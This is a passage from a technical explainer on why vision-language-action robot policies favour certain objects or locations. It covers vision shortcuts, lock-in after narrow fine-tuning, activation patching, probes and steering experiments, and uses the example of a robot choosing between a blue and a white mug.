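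When the robot reaches directly for the blue mug, a failed grasp can't explain the error in that trial, but the policy may not have connected the word "white" to the right mug. The engineer can try "the mug on the right" or another phrase from the policy's training data. If the robot then reaches for the white mug, the original wording caused the error.

An engineer can test the grasp by putting the white mug on the counter by itself. If the robot picks it up in 95% of those trials, a difficult handle is unlikely to explain why it usually brings the blue one. In a simulator, the engineer can attach a mug to the gripper as soon as the fingers close around it. The robot with the grasping problem would then bring the white mug whenever the plan named it, while the robot that ignores its plan would still usually bring the blue one.

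The new plan has to be in place before the arm starts moving. According to *RoboThink* (2026), a policy can follow a corrected instruction only from familiar states, not from the middle of the wrong task. If the engineer changed "blue" to "white" when the gripper was already at the blue mug, the policy might appear to ignore a plan it would have followed from the start.

Sampling several movements from the same starting position can reveal a weaker connection between plan and movement. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a policy generate several movements for each written plan, simulated the results and used a vision-language model to choose the movement that best matched the plan. This raised success by 8% even on familiar tasks. The policy could therefore produce movements that fitted its plan but didn't do so reliably. In the mug example, the engineer would need samples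 from plans naming each colour. If the robot reaches for the white mug three times in ten whichever colour the plan names, those reaches are little evidence that the plan affects the movement.

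## Habits the policy learned from its scenes

When a policy reaches for the blue mug no matter which object its instructions name, it is most likely responding to the camera image. People who record demonstrations usually set up a scene and repeat one task in it many times. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that in such data the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet" when the picture shows a cabinet, and "pick up the bottle" when it shows a bottle. A policy can then learn the right movement from the picture alone, which researchers call a *vision shortcut*.

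### What the picture predicts and what the words add

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the problem with a formula from probability theory, in which a is the action, o the observation and l the instruction:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

The left side is the probability of an action given the picture and the words. It is proportional to P(a | o) times P(l | a, o). The first factor is how likely the action is given the picture alone, and it represents the habit. The second is how well the instruction fits the action. The formula is a way of thinking about the policy, whose network need not compute the two factors separately.

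Suppose the picture alone makes the robot 90% likely to reach for the blue mug and 10% likely to reach for the white one. "Bring a mug" fits both actions equally well, so the robot still takes the blue mug 90% of the time. If the request is for the white mug, and the policy has learned that these words fit a reach for white 99 times better than a reach for blue, the robot will take the white mug 92% of the time. If the policy has learned that they fit only 1.5 times better, the robot will take the white mug just 14% of the time. A policy can therefore have a strong habit and still follow explicit instructions well. The habit then appears mainly when the request leaves the choice open.

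Narrow training data weakens the link between words and actions. Once the policy has the picture, the instruction can add at most as much information about the movement as there is uncertainty about which instruction goes with that picture. If a scene comes with two instructions equally often, that uncertainty is one bit, but if one of them accounts for 99% of the demonstrations, it is only 0.08 bits. *APT* shows that a policy that ignores language can get within this small amount of the best possible training score. Because such a policy is also simpler, training tends to produce it.

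### Taking the instruction away

Fang and colleagues first tested three policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which the policies had been trained. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter VLA, still succeeded in 69.1% of trials on average, compared with 97.1% normally. The rate fell from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5 and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0.

The result may depend on how researchers blank out the instruction. On one group of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 succeeded 56.6% of the time without instructions in this study but 31.6% in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. A policy trained with instructions may also fail because a missing instruction is unlike its training data.

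Lian and colleagues avoided that problem by training a policy without instructions from the start. On 24 tabletop tasks for a simulated humanoid, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with instructions. With 50 trials per task, a gap this small could easily be chance. The pictures evidently contained almost everything the policy needed, but this doesn't prove that the policy trained with instructions ignored them.

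The shortcut worked only in familiar surroundings. When the researchers trained a vision-only policy on recordings of real robots and tested it in a simulator that looked different, it almost never succeeded. A household robot might likewise lose both its habit and much of its competence in a new kitchen.

### Naming a different object

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF (CF for "counterfactual") to test what happens when the instruction conflicts with the scene. It keeps LIBERO's layouts but gives the robot other tasks that are possible in them. Some of the 50 tasks name an object that was only part of the background in training, and others name one that never appeared in the policy's LIBERO training. The researchers ran 50 trials per task and recorded whether the gripper touched the named object and whether it touched the object from the original task. A single trial can count towards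 both figures.

| Policy | Success on original tasks without an instruction | Touches the newly named object | Touches the trained object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.1% | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0.5 | 51.7% | 30.8% | 65.6% |
| π0 | 18.5% | 28.8% | 63.0% |

When the instruction named something else, π0 touched the trained object almost as often as π0.5 did. π0's habit seems weak in the first column, but removing the instruction may have stopped it from working. This test can therefore miss a habit that a conflicting instruction reveals.

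*LA4VLA* (2026) reports a similar conflict in predicted movements. When the researchers kept the instruction but swapped the picture for one that suggested another action, the predicted movement could deviate from the instruction.

These failures show which object the robot takes by default when the instruction has too little influence. That object would be a good first guess for what the robot takes when a request leaves the choice open.

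### Removing the trained object

The study comes closest to testing preference when it changes the available options. Fang and colleagues took the 15 tasks that name background objects, removed the trained object from each scene and gave the same instructions again. Averaged over the three policies, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and task success rose from 20% to 40%.

A robot that misses the named object might be unable to recognise or reach it, or might be able to reach it but go for the trained object instead. Only the second involves a choice. If inability had caused every miss, removing the trained object would have made no difference. Success instead rose by 25 percentage points, which suggests that in about a quarter of trials the robot could have reached the named object but went for the trained one.

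Removing the trained object raised π0.5's rate of contact with the named object from 39.3% to 68.5%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 6.8% to 31.9%. OpenVLA-OFT therefore still missed the named object in more than two thirds of those trials.

Removing an object also makes the scene look less like the training scenes, which could weaken the habit by itself. Putting an unfamiliar object in the same place would help separate the two effects. For a true preference test, researchers would have to tell the robot to "pick up any object" and count its choices before and after they removed its usual pick.

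### A favourite object or a favourite place

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a robot may be returning to a place rather than choosing an object. In five LIBERO tasks, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six policies almost always closed it where the requested object had been in training, even though the other object was now there. The sixth, π0.5, reached the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 trials.

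The researchers then kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went to the location used in the scene's original task. But π0, a variant of it and usually π0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in the training scenes for that object. The words affected how these policies moved, but sent the arm to a remembered location instead of to the object in the picture.

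Some of the contacts with trained objects in LIBERO-CF could therefore occur because the policy moves the arm to a familiar place. The word "mug" might likewise send the mug robot's arm to the left end of the counter. If the arm still goes there after the household removes the blue mug, the mug's colour doesn't explain the movement.

A small experiment by Fang and colleagues on a real arm also found a strong bias towards a location. They retrained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and a single demonstration of each of two alternatives. With three drinks cans of the same shape, the robot went for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials of the alternatives. With three identical white cups, it had learned to take the middle one. When told to take the left or right cup, it went for the correct one in only 5 of 20 trials and took the middle cup in the other 15.

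The policy can also learn a habitual order. After being trained to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, the robot often put the apple first even when told to start with the banana. When told to move only the apple, it frequently moved both.

### Measuring a habit by subtraction

Fang and colleagues' remedy, *counterfactual action guidance*, compares what the policy would do with and without the instruction:

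guided action = a_without + ω × (a_with − a_without)

The difference in brackets estimates what the words contribute, and ω sets how strongly they count. Suppose that without an instruction the policy would move the hand 10 cm left, towards the blue mug, and that with an instruction naming the white mug it would move the hand 4 cm left. The words shift the movement 6 cm to the right, which isn't enough to change its direction. Setting ω to 1 leaves the policy as it was. At 1.5 the hand moves 1 cm left, and at 3 it moves 8 cm right, towards the white mug. The researchers used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depended most on the picture. Larger values reduced the influence of the habit further but eventually made the robot clumsier.

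The same subtraction can also be used for measurement, because the action without language estimates the habit and the difference estimates the words' influence on it. An engineer could calculate both for a scene before the arm moves, using the same random noise each time. If the policy heads for the blue mug with a blank instruction and again with "bring a mug", the open request leaves the habit in place. Naming the white mug would then show how much influence an explicit instruction has. As with the sensitivity measure S, a large difference need not mean a different mug, so the engineer should still check the estimate against the arm's actual reaches.

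The action without language can come from π0.5 with its instruction blanked or from a separate policy trained without language. Guidance with the blanked instruction raised contact with the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%. Guidance with the separate policy raised it to 46.3% and reduced contact with the trained object from 65.6% to 52.2%. The separate policy probably gives a better estimate of the habit because it was trained to act without language. Even with the separate policy, π0.5 touched the trained object more often than the named one.

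Zhang and colleagues object that this subtraction mixes two effects of the instruction. The words can help the policy find the object in the current picture, but they can also send the arm to where the object used to be. These effects might cancel out, leaving a difference near zero even though the words influenced the policy. By blocking separate routes inside π0.5, the researchers strengthened the first effect and suppressed the second, which raised the share of trials in which the robot reached a moved object from 22.0% to 52.6%.

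*LangForce* compares the policy's predictions with and without language during training. It rewards the policy when its planned action carries information about the instruction that the picture alone doesn't provide. Success on the 24 humanoid tasks rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. On a real arm, with a block whose colour didn't appear in the demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 of 30 for the ordinary version. The method helps, but the policy is still unreliable with unfamiliar requests.

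### Lock-in after narrow training

A policy can acquire such a habit in its last round of training, when a buyer or developer adapts a general model to one job. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 further on 80 or 100 demonstrations of a single task and then changed the instruction. They call the resulting fixation *lock-in*, which can be a fixation on an object or attribute ("concept lock-in") or on a location ("spatial lock-in").

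One of their tasks closely resembles the mug example. Several mugs stood at random places on a table, and every demonstration put the green one on a plate. Because the green mug's position varied, a later failure to pick up a red or blue mug is hard to attribute to where that mug stood. The researchers compared RETAIN, an existing method that blends the retrained policy's weights with the original ones, with two versions of their own method. Both of their versions limit how much training changes the part of the network that processes images, and one also adds guidance when the robot acts.

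| Request in training | New request | RETAIN | Image processing preserved | Image processing preserved, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green mug on plate | Red or blue mug on plate | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Mug on left plate | Mug on right plate | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Right cup to box | Left cup to box | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

RETAIN succeeded in at least 18 of 20 trials of each original request, so an ordinary performance test would have missed the problem entirely.

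Preserving the image processing overcame most of the colour habit but had no effect on the habit of going to one side. Overcoming that habit required guidance, which here contrasts the new request with the training request instead of a blank one. With 20 trials per task, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between 17 successes and none is clear. An owner who has traced a preference to the policy may therefore still need to know whether it concerns colour or position before choosing a repair.

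When Huang and colleagues also replaced "right plate" with the meaningless "write plate", the robot put the mug on the left plate, as in training. The guidance evidently depended on the meaning of the new request and didn't simply push the arm away from its habit. The garbled request also barely specified a side, and the robot fell back on the one it had learned.

More varied training can remove a robot's apparent preference without teaching it to follow instructions. A version of π0.5 trained on a large, varied collection of demonstrations moved the left cup in 11 of 20 trials when told to, and the right cup in 8 of 20. According to the researchers, it seemed to switch between the cups at random.

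### Whether the habit is a sensible guess

If the scene and the task always matched in training, the scene was a reliable guide to the task, and a policy that followed it did what its training rewarded. The habit is also harmless when a request leaves the choice open, as when either mug will do.

This account explains well how the habit begins, but it works less well once the user names another object. The instruction is then the best available evidence of what the user wants, so it should count for more than the scene. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that π0.5 did a task in 29 of 30 trials when told *not* to do it. This could fairly be explained by the policy never having seen an instruction conflict with a scene, which gave it no chance to learn which to follow.

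The foundation model inside a policy can also affect which habits the policy picks up from its demonstrations. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. Some policies did the task that matched the camera angle instead of the one in the instruction. SmolVLA, a small model, never did. When the researchers rebuilt SmolVLA around other vision-language models, it generally did worse, and the version with PaliGemma, the model inside π0, was the most prone to following the camera angle.

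SmolVLA can still learn shortcuts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the cue was the arrangement of objects, it was among the policies that returned to the original task's location. An engineer who has ruled out one visual cue still has to test the others.

Language has much more influence when the training scenes are ambiguous. In three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, each scene belongs to one task, and Lian and colleagues' vision-only policy succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of trials. In the fourth, the same arrangement of objects serves several tasks, and the vision-only policy succeeded in only 9.8% of trials. The policy with language succeeded in 97.4%, so it must have been using the instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* likewise found that, across models, policies given a missing or wrong instruction succeeded at least twice as often on visually clear tasks as on ambiguous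 ones.

A choice between two mugs on a counter is ambiguous to the policy only if its demonstrations included both choices in similar scenes. If people always took the blue mug, the policy could learn to choose it from the image alone, and even an explicit request for the white one may fail. If people took either mug and the instruction always named the colour, training gave the policy a reason to learn the colour words. "Bring a mug" then leaves out the colour, and the robot may favour whichever mug was more common in the demonstrations.

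Lian and colleagues therefore recommend collecting more demonstrations in ambiguous scenes. Even a few may help a lot. In four of the alternative tasks on Fang and colleagues' real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 of 40 with one each and 22 of 40 with two each. Adding guidance to the two-demonstration version raised this to 30 of 40. For the mug robot, this would mean leaving both mugs on the counter, varying which one is on the left, and recording people fetching each colour when the instruction names it.

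## Finding the choice inside the policy network

An engineer who has traced the preference for blue mugs to the policy may want to know where in the policy it arises. In a VLA such as π0.5, the vision-language part and the action expert form one trained network, and neither would work if the other were replaced with its counterpart from another robot. The engineer can instead leave both in place and change the numbers they compute.

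Such a network keeps a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word, image patch and planned movement. Each of its layers reads these lists and adds its results to them. The action expert in π0.5 has 18 layers and keeps 1,024 numbers for each of the 50 movements in a chunk.

### Reading activations and changing them

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose the robot brings whichever mug the instruction names. The engineer stores the activations from a run with "bring the white mug", starts a run with "bring the blue mug" and overwrites one layer with the stored values:

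effect of the layer = result with the copied activations − result without them

If the arm now goes to the white mug, the copied activations caused the change, because everything else about the run stayed the same.

A *linear probe* is a simple formula, fitted to many examples, that predicts something such as the type of instruction from a layer's activations. It reads the activations without changing them, so an accurate probe shows that the information is present but not that the policy uses it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, probes on the late layers identified which kind of prompt a policy had received, such as a correct, empty or negated one, with over 99% accuracy. But when the researchers changed only the object's name in π0.5's instruction, they found no reliable difference in where the gripper ended up, in 460 trials across three groups of tasks. They also ran a causal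 test by erasing the information that probes used to predict π0.5's movements. The policy then failed at its tasks, so it did depend on that information.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. A feature is often easier to interpret than a single activation. For example, it may be active mainly when a task involves a bowl. This correlation doesn't show that the feature affects the robot's behavior, which requires changing the feature and seeing the robot behave differently. In π0.5, one feature alone separated tasks that involve opening something from the rest without error. But in another group of tasks, switching off a feature chosen for its link to a concept left the success rate at 93%, while switching off one linked to the arm's movements lowered the rate by 14 percentage points.

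Rewriting the activations can also damage the policy. When the researchers averaged the activations over the 50 movements before rewriting them, π0.5's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the rewritten version captured more than 95% of the variation. When they rewrote each movement separately, the success rate was 81.3%. An engineer therefore has to check that the robot still works with the rewritten activations before drawing conclusions from their features.

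*Steering* means adding a chosen pattern to the activations, or holding some of them at a fixed value, while the robot works. If steering sends the arm to the white mug, that change caused the reach. The robot's usual preference for blue could still come from somewhere else, just as a push can turn a shopping trolley even though a bad wheel is what normally makes it pull left.

### Copying one task into another

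The main experiment in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, which the researchers posted in March 2026 and later revised, applies patching to whole episodes. They recorded π0.5's activations while it successfully carried out task A. Then they gave it task B in a different scene and overwrote the last two layers of its action expert with the recorded values at every step. They compared each resulting movement with the movements from both original tasks:

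Δ = cos(patched movement, task A's movement) − cos(patched movement, task B's movement)

The cosine is 1 for movements in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A Δ above 0.05 counts as following task A, a Δ below −0.05 as following task B, and anything in between as a tie.

π0.5 followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, although its cameras showed scene B and its instruction described task B. It completed task B in only 2.6%. When the researchers inserted random numbers of the same overall size, 45.5% of 200 episodes came out closer to task A, about what chance would produce. The recorded activations therefore redirected the arm through their content, and any equally large disturbance would not have done the same.

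The measure behind the 99.6% figure is fairly generous because it compares directions of movement rather than whole paths. When judged by the shape of the path, 87.0% of 338 episodes were closer to task A. In a separate set of 54 episodes, 100% counted as following task A with the recorded steps in the right order, and 87.0% still did when the steps were shuffled.

The researchers repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial arm, with a version of π0.5 trained on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. They used two of the tasks: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. The table shows how often the arm did the recorded task instead of the instructed one.

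| Values inserted into the action expert | Blocks recording, told to move the toy | Toy recording, told to stack the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random numbers of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The figure for the toy is lower mostly because the arm sometimes failed to grip it. In every trial with recorded activations, the arm first reached for the object from the recording, and it went off course only after failing to grip the toy. Counting first reaches would therefore have given 26 of 26 in both directions.

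In 50 more trials, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. The arm went to the old position every time and closed on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there. They conclude that the action expert holds a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

That conclusion goes further than the patching results. The two overwritten layers are the last ones before the network outputs the movement, so the policy has no later stage at which to use what it works out from scene B. The researchers report that if the random noise also matches, copying these layers reproduces the recorded movement exactly. The test is therefore close to replaying a recording of the arm, which would also miss an object that had moved. Without patching, the same policy reached for the object in its new position. Zhang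 and colleagues swapped two objects without altering the network, and their experiment is better evidence that a policy returns to remembered places.

The same problem would affect a test on the mug robot. Copying the last layers' activations from a trial in which it took the blue mug would send the arm to where that mug had been, regardless of which part of the policy produced the choice. Patching the action expert's earlier layers one at a time would be more useful. Later layers could still respond to the current scene, and the earliest layer at which patching redirects the arm would show by what point the choice had reached the action expert.

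Weaker patching also lets the policy respond to some extent. When the researchers mixed recorded and live activations in equal parts, π0.5 followed the recorded task in 34 of 35 episodes. With one quarter recorded, it followed that task in only 4 episodes and completed its own in 19, down from 34 without patching. An intervention can evidently make a robot clumsy even when it is too weak to change the robot's destination, so failed trials need a separate count.

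### Which part selects the goal

The researchers patched the two parts of the SmolVLA policy, the action expert and the vision-language part, separately. Patching the action expert made the robot follow the recorded task in 78.6% of episodes, compared with 25.6% for the vision-language part. In the failed episodes, an arm with a patched action expert reached for the wrong place, while one with a patched vision-language part tended to stall until time ran out.

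Another experiment provides the best evidence about goals. In scenes that allowed several tasks, the researchers replaced the instruction for a chosen task with meaningless filler of the same length, and the policies then rarely did that task. They then edited the vision-language part's activations, mostly at the positions of the filler words, to resemble those the real instruction produces. The table gives each policy's success rate on the chosen task with its most successful edit.

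| Policy | Real instruction | Filler | Filler with an edit for the chosen task | Filler with an edit for another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93% | 8% | 91% | 1% |
| SmolVLA | 92% | 0% | 88% | 1% |
| X-VLA | 96% | 2% | 56% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 91% | 3% | 93% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 20% | 27% | 0% |

The edits restored the goal in four of the five policies, although only partly in X-VLA, a model of about 1 billion parameters built for several kinds of robot. They made little difference in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part. In π0.5, adding a single pattern to all the instruction positions in an early layer gave a 75% success rate, compared with 4% for a random pattern of the same size. The researchers had tried two later layers without success, which suggests that π0.5 takes in the instruction in its early layers.

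The researchers conclude that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action expert produces the movement. The edits support this well for tasks named in an instruction. But the design made a result like this likely, because the action expert receives words and images only through the vision-language part.

When an instruction leaves the choice open, as in "bring a mug", the vision-language part might already favour the blue mug, or it might represent both mugs equally and leave the action expert to default to the left one. The edits can't distinguish these cases because they supply a goal that the policy already carries out when instructed. The researchers also didn't test whether an edit could override a competing instruction.

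Probe results fit the proposed division but add little causal evidence. In π0.5, probes identified the task from the vision-language part with up to 76.4% accuracy, while accuracy in the action expert ended at 62.6%. The researchers also swapped in values from another task for the 20 numbers in the action expert's last layer that best distinguished four tasks. The robot usually carried on with its original task, but replacing the 15 numbers most closely linked to the direction of movement made equally little difference. Changing so few of the 1,024 numbers may therefore have been too weak a test to show whether those 20 control the goal.

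The researchers suggest that when a robot fails, a confident reach to the wrong place points to the action expert, while never committing to a movement points to the vision-language part. This advice would be risky for the household with the blue mug, because the researchers' own edits to the vision-language part made robots complete a chosen task. A smooth reach for the blue mug could therefore start there too.

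### How well the results hold in other policies

Copying activations from another task almost always stopped a policy from completing its own task. How often the policy then followed the other task depended heavily on the policy and on how the researchers counted such cases.

| Policy | Followed the copied task, ties left out | Followed the copied task, ties counted | Completed its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
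| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7%, from the hand's motion | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

For X-VLA, 60% of steps were ties, so the 99.8% describes only the other 40%. For GR00T, comparing the policy's commands gave 57.0%, while comparing the motion of the robot's hand gave 6.7%. The lower figure also includes ties and comes from fewer episodes, but the gap is too large to say that GR00T reliably followed the copied task rather than just failing at its own.

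The researchers attribute the resistance behind SmolVLA's 52.1% to the way its two parts alternate. But SmolVLA's software limited them to overwriting what one component of each layer adds, while the results of earlier layers passed through unchanged. In π0.5 they overwrote everything, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two results comes from the policies themselves.

Removing layers was even less informative. Setting any one of X-VLA's 24 layers to zero lowered its success rate to 0%. Because every layer gave the same result, the test can't identify one as the source of a choice. Zeroing a layer's full output also deletes what the earlier layers contributed, so a total failure is weak evidence of what that layer itself does.

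Every policy in the study had extra training on a narrow set of tasks, which might have led it to memorise movements. To check whether the amount of data mattered, the researchers trained π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations. It followed the copied task in all 54 episodes each time. The demonstrations all came from the same ten tasks, but copying the last layers would probably redirect a broadly trained policy just as well.

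Features inside the policy network give some evidence that training data matters. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found some features for general movements and others for particular memorised episodes. Training on small datasets strengthened the memorised features. Larger datasets favoured the general ones, as did knowledge insulation, which shields the vision-language part of the model from changes while the policy learns to move. A household robot trained on varied data might therefore differ considerably from these benchmark policies. Also, the only physical test of copying between tasks covers one policy and one pair of tasks.

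Prompt test results also vary between policies. In one group of tasks where the scene makes the goal fairly clear, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time with an empty instruction, GR00T 70% and SmolVLA 0%. But a version of SmolVLA trained for another benchmark, MetaWorld, depended less on the instruction, succeeding on that benchmark's easy tasks 82% of the time without one and 85% with one. An earlier version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, based on three policies, claimed that vision "completely dominates". The revision limits this claim to four of five architectures and to scenes that reveal the goal.

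### Which words affect the movement

Task success is a coarse measure of how much the instruction matters to a robot, so Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, measured predicted movements instead. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and changed the instructions in five ways: substituting a synonym, a more general word, the opposite direction ("left" for "right") or an object that wasn't in the scene, or removing the instruction. Then they patched the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, one layer at a time, and measured how each patch changed the error relative to the demonstrated movement.

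Reversing a direction had the largest effect in the early layers of both policies. In GR00T, naming an absent object had about the same effect as using a synonym for the real one. For a robot choosing between mugs, this suggests "the left mug" might influence the movement more than "the blue mug". But after training on the demonstrations in *Breaking Lock-In*, π0.5 couldn't follow a request for the other side, so a strong internal response to "left" doesn't guarantee a reach to the left.

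The layers where the effects appeared also differed between policies. In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in roughly the first ten layers and followed a regular pattern, probably because only every fourth layer takes in words. In π0.5, they were strongest in the earliest layers and some later ones. So an engineer who finds a colour preference at layer 5 of one policy has no reason to expect it at layer 5 of another.

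These tests used recorded images without moving a robot. Wulff and Cangelosi also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, even when the changed instruction called for a different movement. Their results therefore show that words influence the predicted movement, but not that the policy interprets them correctly. This is compatible with the finding that policies often succeed without instructions, because a word can change the movement slightly without changing which task the robot completes.

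The study also tested a popular shortcut. Exact patching needs a separate run for every layer, while *attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (clean activations − changed activations) · gradient

The gradient describes how the error would respond to a tiny change in each activation, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The estimate assumes that a large change works like a tiny one scaled up. In GR00T this was nearly true, and the estimates correlated with exact patching at 0.946, where 1 is a perfect match. In π0.5 the correlation was only 0.089. When the direction was reversed, the estimate was near zero at several layers where exact patching found a large effect. Someone searching π0.5 for a preference with these estimates alone could easily dismiss the right layer.

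### Steering an open choice

Some steering experiments come closer to preferences because they change something the task leaves open. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed how fast and how high a robot moved. Each neuron in certain parts of a VLA adds a fixed pattern to the activations, and researchers can identify the words that pattern makes more likely. Häon and colleagues picked neurons whose words related to "slow", "fast", "low" or "high" and held them at a fixed value while the policy ran.

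In simulation, the "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's hand move about 28% further on average than the "slow" ones. The researchers also trained π0-FAST, a variant of π0, to put a toy penguin in a basket with a physical arm. People lifted the penguin to different heights in the demonstrations, and the instruction never mentioned height. Over ten trials per condition, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths. In a second task, the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements, but the researchers only calculated the steered movements, and the arm carried out the unsteered ones. Random neurons made little difference, and adding words such as "low" to the prompt had a weaker effect than steering.

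Intervening on the "high" and "fast" neurons barely changed the behaviour. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy may already have treated its normal movements as high and fast. Alternatively, these neurons may have had little influence in that policy. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Steering by colour has worked less well. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a test very similar to the choice between mugs, in which a robot running π0.5 heard "Approach the chips" with red and yellow chips in front of it. The researchers applied the neuron method with words for red or yellow and measured how close the robot came to each colour:

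preference score = smallest distance to yellow − smallest distance to red

A positive score means that the robot came closer to red. Neither set of neurons consistently moved the robot towards the colour associated with that set, and the scores overlapped with those for random neurons. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. The test had only ten trials per condition, balanced for position, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It also used only six neurons for each colour and one steering strength. Still, finding neurons associated with the word "red" is not enough to show that they control a choice of red objects.

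Features from sparse autoencoders may do better. According to the summary in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Swann and colleagues steered π0.5's choice of object on a physical arm while its instruction was empty. The same summary reports that Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed both π0.5's grasp and the object it chose by making the smallest correction to its activations that would do so. An empty instruction doesn't specify an object, so these experiments show that activations inside the policy can determine an apparent preference. They don't show whether the same activations produce the preferences a robot has without steering.

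A feature that sends the arm to a particular object may also represent a place. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* points out that an object and its position in training vary together in every feature a policy learns. If the blue mug was always on the left in the demonstrations, a "blue mug" feature could equally be a "left end of the counter" feature. Swapping the two mugs and then steering with the feature would distinguish the two. The arm would go to the blue mug on the right if the feature represents the mug, or to the left end, where the white mug now stands, if it represents the place.

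An engineer could find suitable features by comparing two groups of trials. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes subtracting the average features of one group from those of the other and turning the difference into a steering pattern. *SteerAct* (2026) selects the single feature whose activity over time best separates successful from failed trials, and uses its recent activity to adjust the steering as the robot works. Both methods are designed to improve success, but an engineer could instead compare trials in which the robot took the blue mug with trials in which it took the white one.

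In π0.5, the same image and instruction always produce the same activations in the vision-language part, and only the action expert starts from random noise. If the robot takes the blue mug rather than the white one in nine of ten identical trials, the noise determines which trial is the exception, but the vision-language part may still be responsible for the overall preference for blue. Comparing the blue and white trials from one unchanged scene would therefore show the effect of the noise without showing what causes the preference.

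A better comparison would use the instructions "bring the blue mug" and "bring the white mug", with the mugs in many arrangements, to find the pattern in the vision-language part that separates the two colours. The engineer would then remove that pattern while the robot is told only "bring a mug". Suppose the robot now reaches for the blue mug first 50% of the time instead of 90%, still picks up mugs as reliably as before, and shows no change when a random pattern of the same size is removed instead. The preference then depends on colour information in the vision-language part. If the rate stays at 90%, the engineer should look for a pattern linked to position, or for a tendency in the action expert.

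Removing a feature can also make the robot fail at its task. In most layers of the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T, switching off a single feature cut the success rate by at least half in 40% or more of the feature-task pairs tested. If a robot picked 90 blue mugs and 10 white ones in 100 trials before the removal, and 45 and 5 in another 100 trials after it, its preference for blue would be unchanged.

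## Controllers, safety filters and the body

Even if a policy treats two mugs alike, its robot may keep bringing the blue one. A safety filter may change the policy's command, the controller converts it into motor commands, and the body carries it out with the joints and hands it has. Any of the three can make the robot seem to favour one side, avoid a person or lose its temper.

An engineer can narrow down the cause by recording three things at the same moments: the command the policy proposed, the command that reached the controller, and the movement that followed. If the proposed command would already move the robot toward the blue mug, the cause lies in the policy or above it. The first difference between the records matters most, because it changes what the policy's cameras show next.

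### Walking habits from reward terms

Engineers often train walking controllers by *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller tries out movements in a simulator and a formula, called the reward, scores them. The reward usually has terms for walking at the commanded speed, staying upright and saving energy. An instruction such as "Walk to the counter" doesn't specify how far the knees bend or how hard the feet land, so the controller learns whatever gait scores well. That gait is an apparent preference in the sense used here.

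*ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three controllers on BRUCE, a 70 cm tall humanoid. One plans the robot's steps from a physical model. Another learned to walk with a penalty for energy use in its reward. The third, also called ECO, learned under an explicit limit on energy use.

| Controller on the physical robot | Speed | Motor power | Body height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a physical model | 0.124 m/s | 9.12 W | 34.8 cm |
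| Learned, with an energy penalty | 0.126 m/s | 3.91 W | 37.5 cm |
| Learned, with an energy limit (ECO) | 0.122 m/s | 1.75 W | 37.9 cm |

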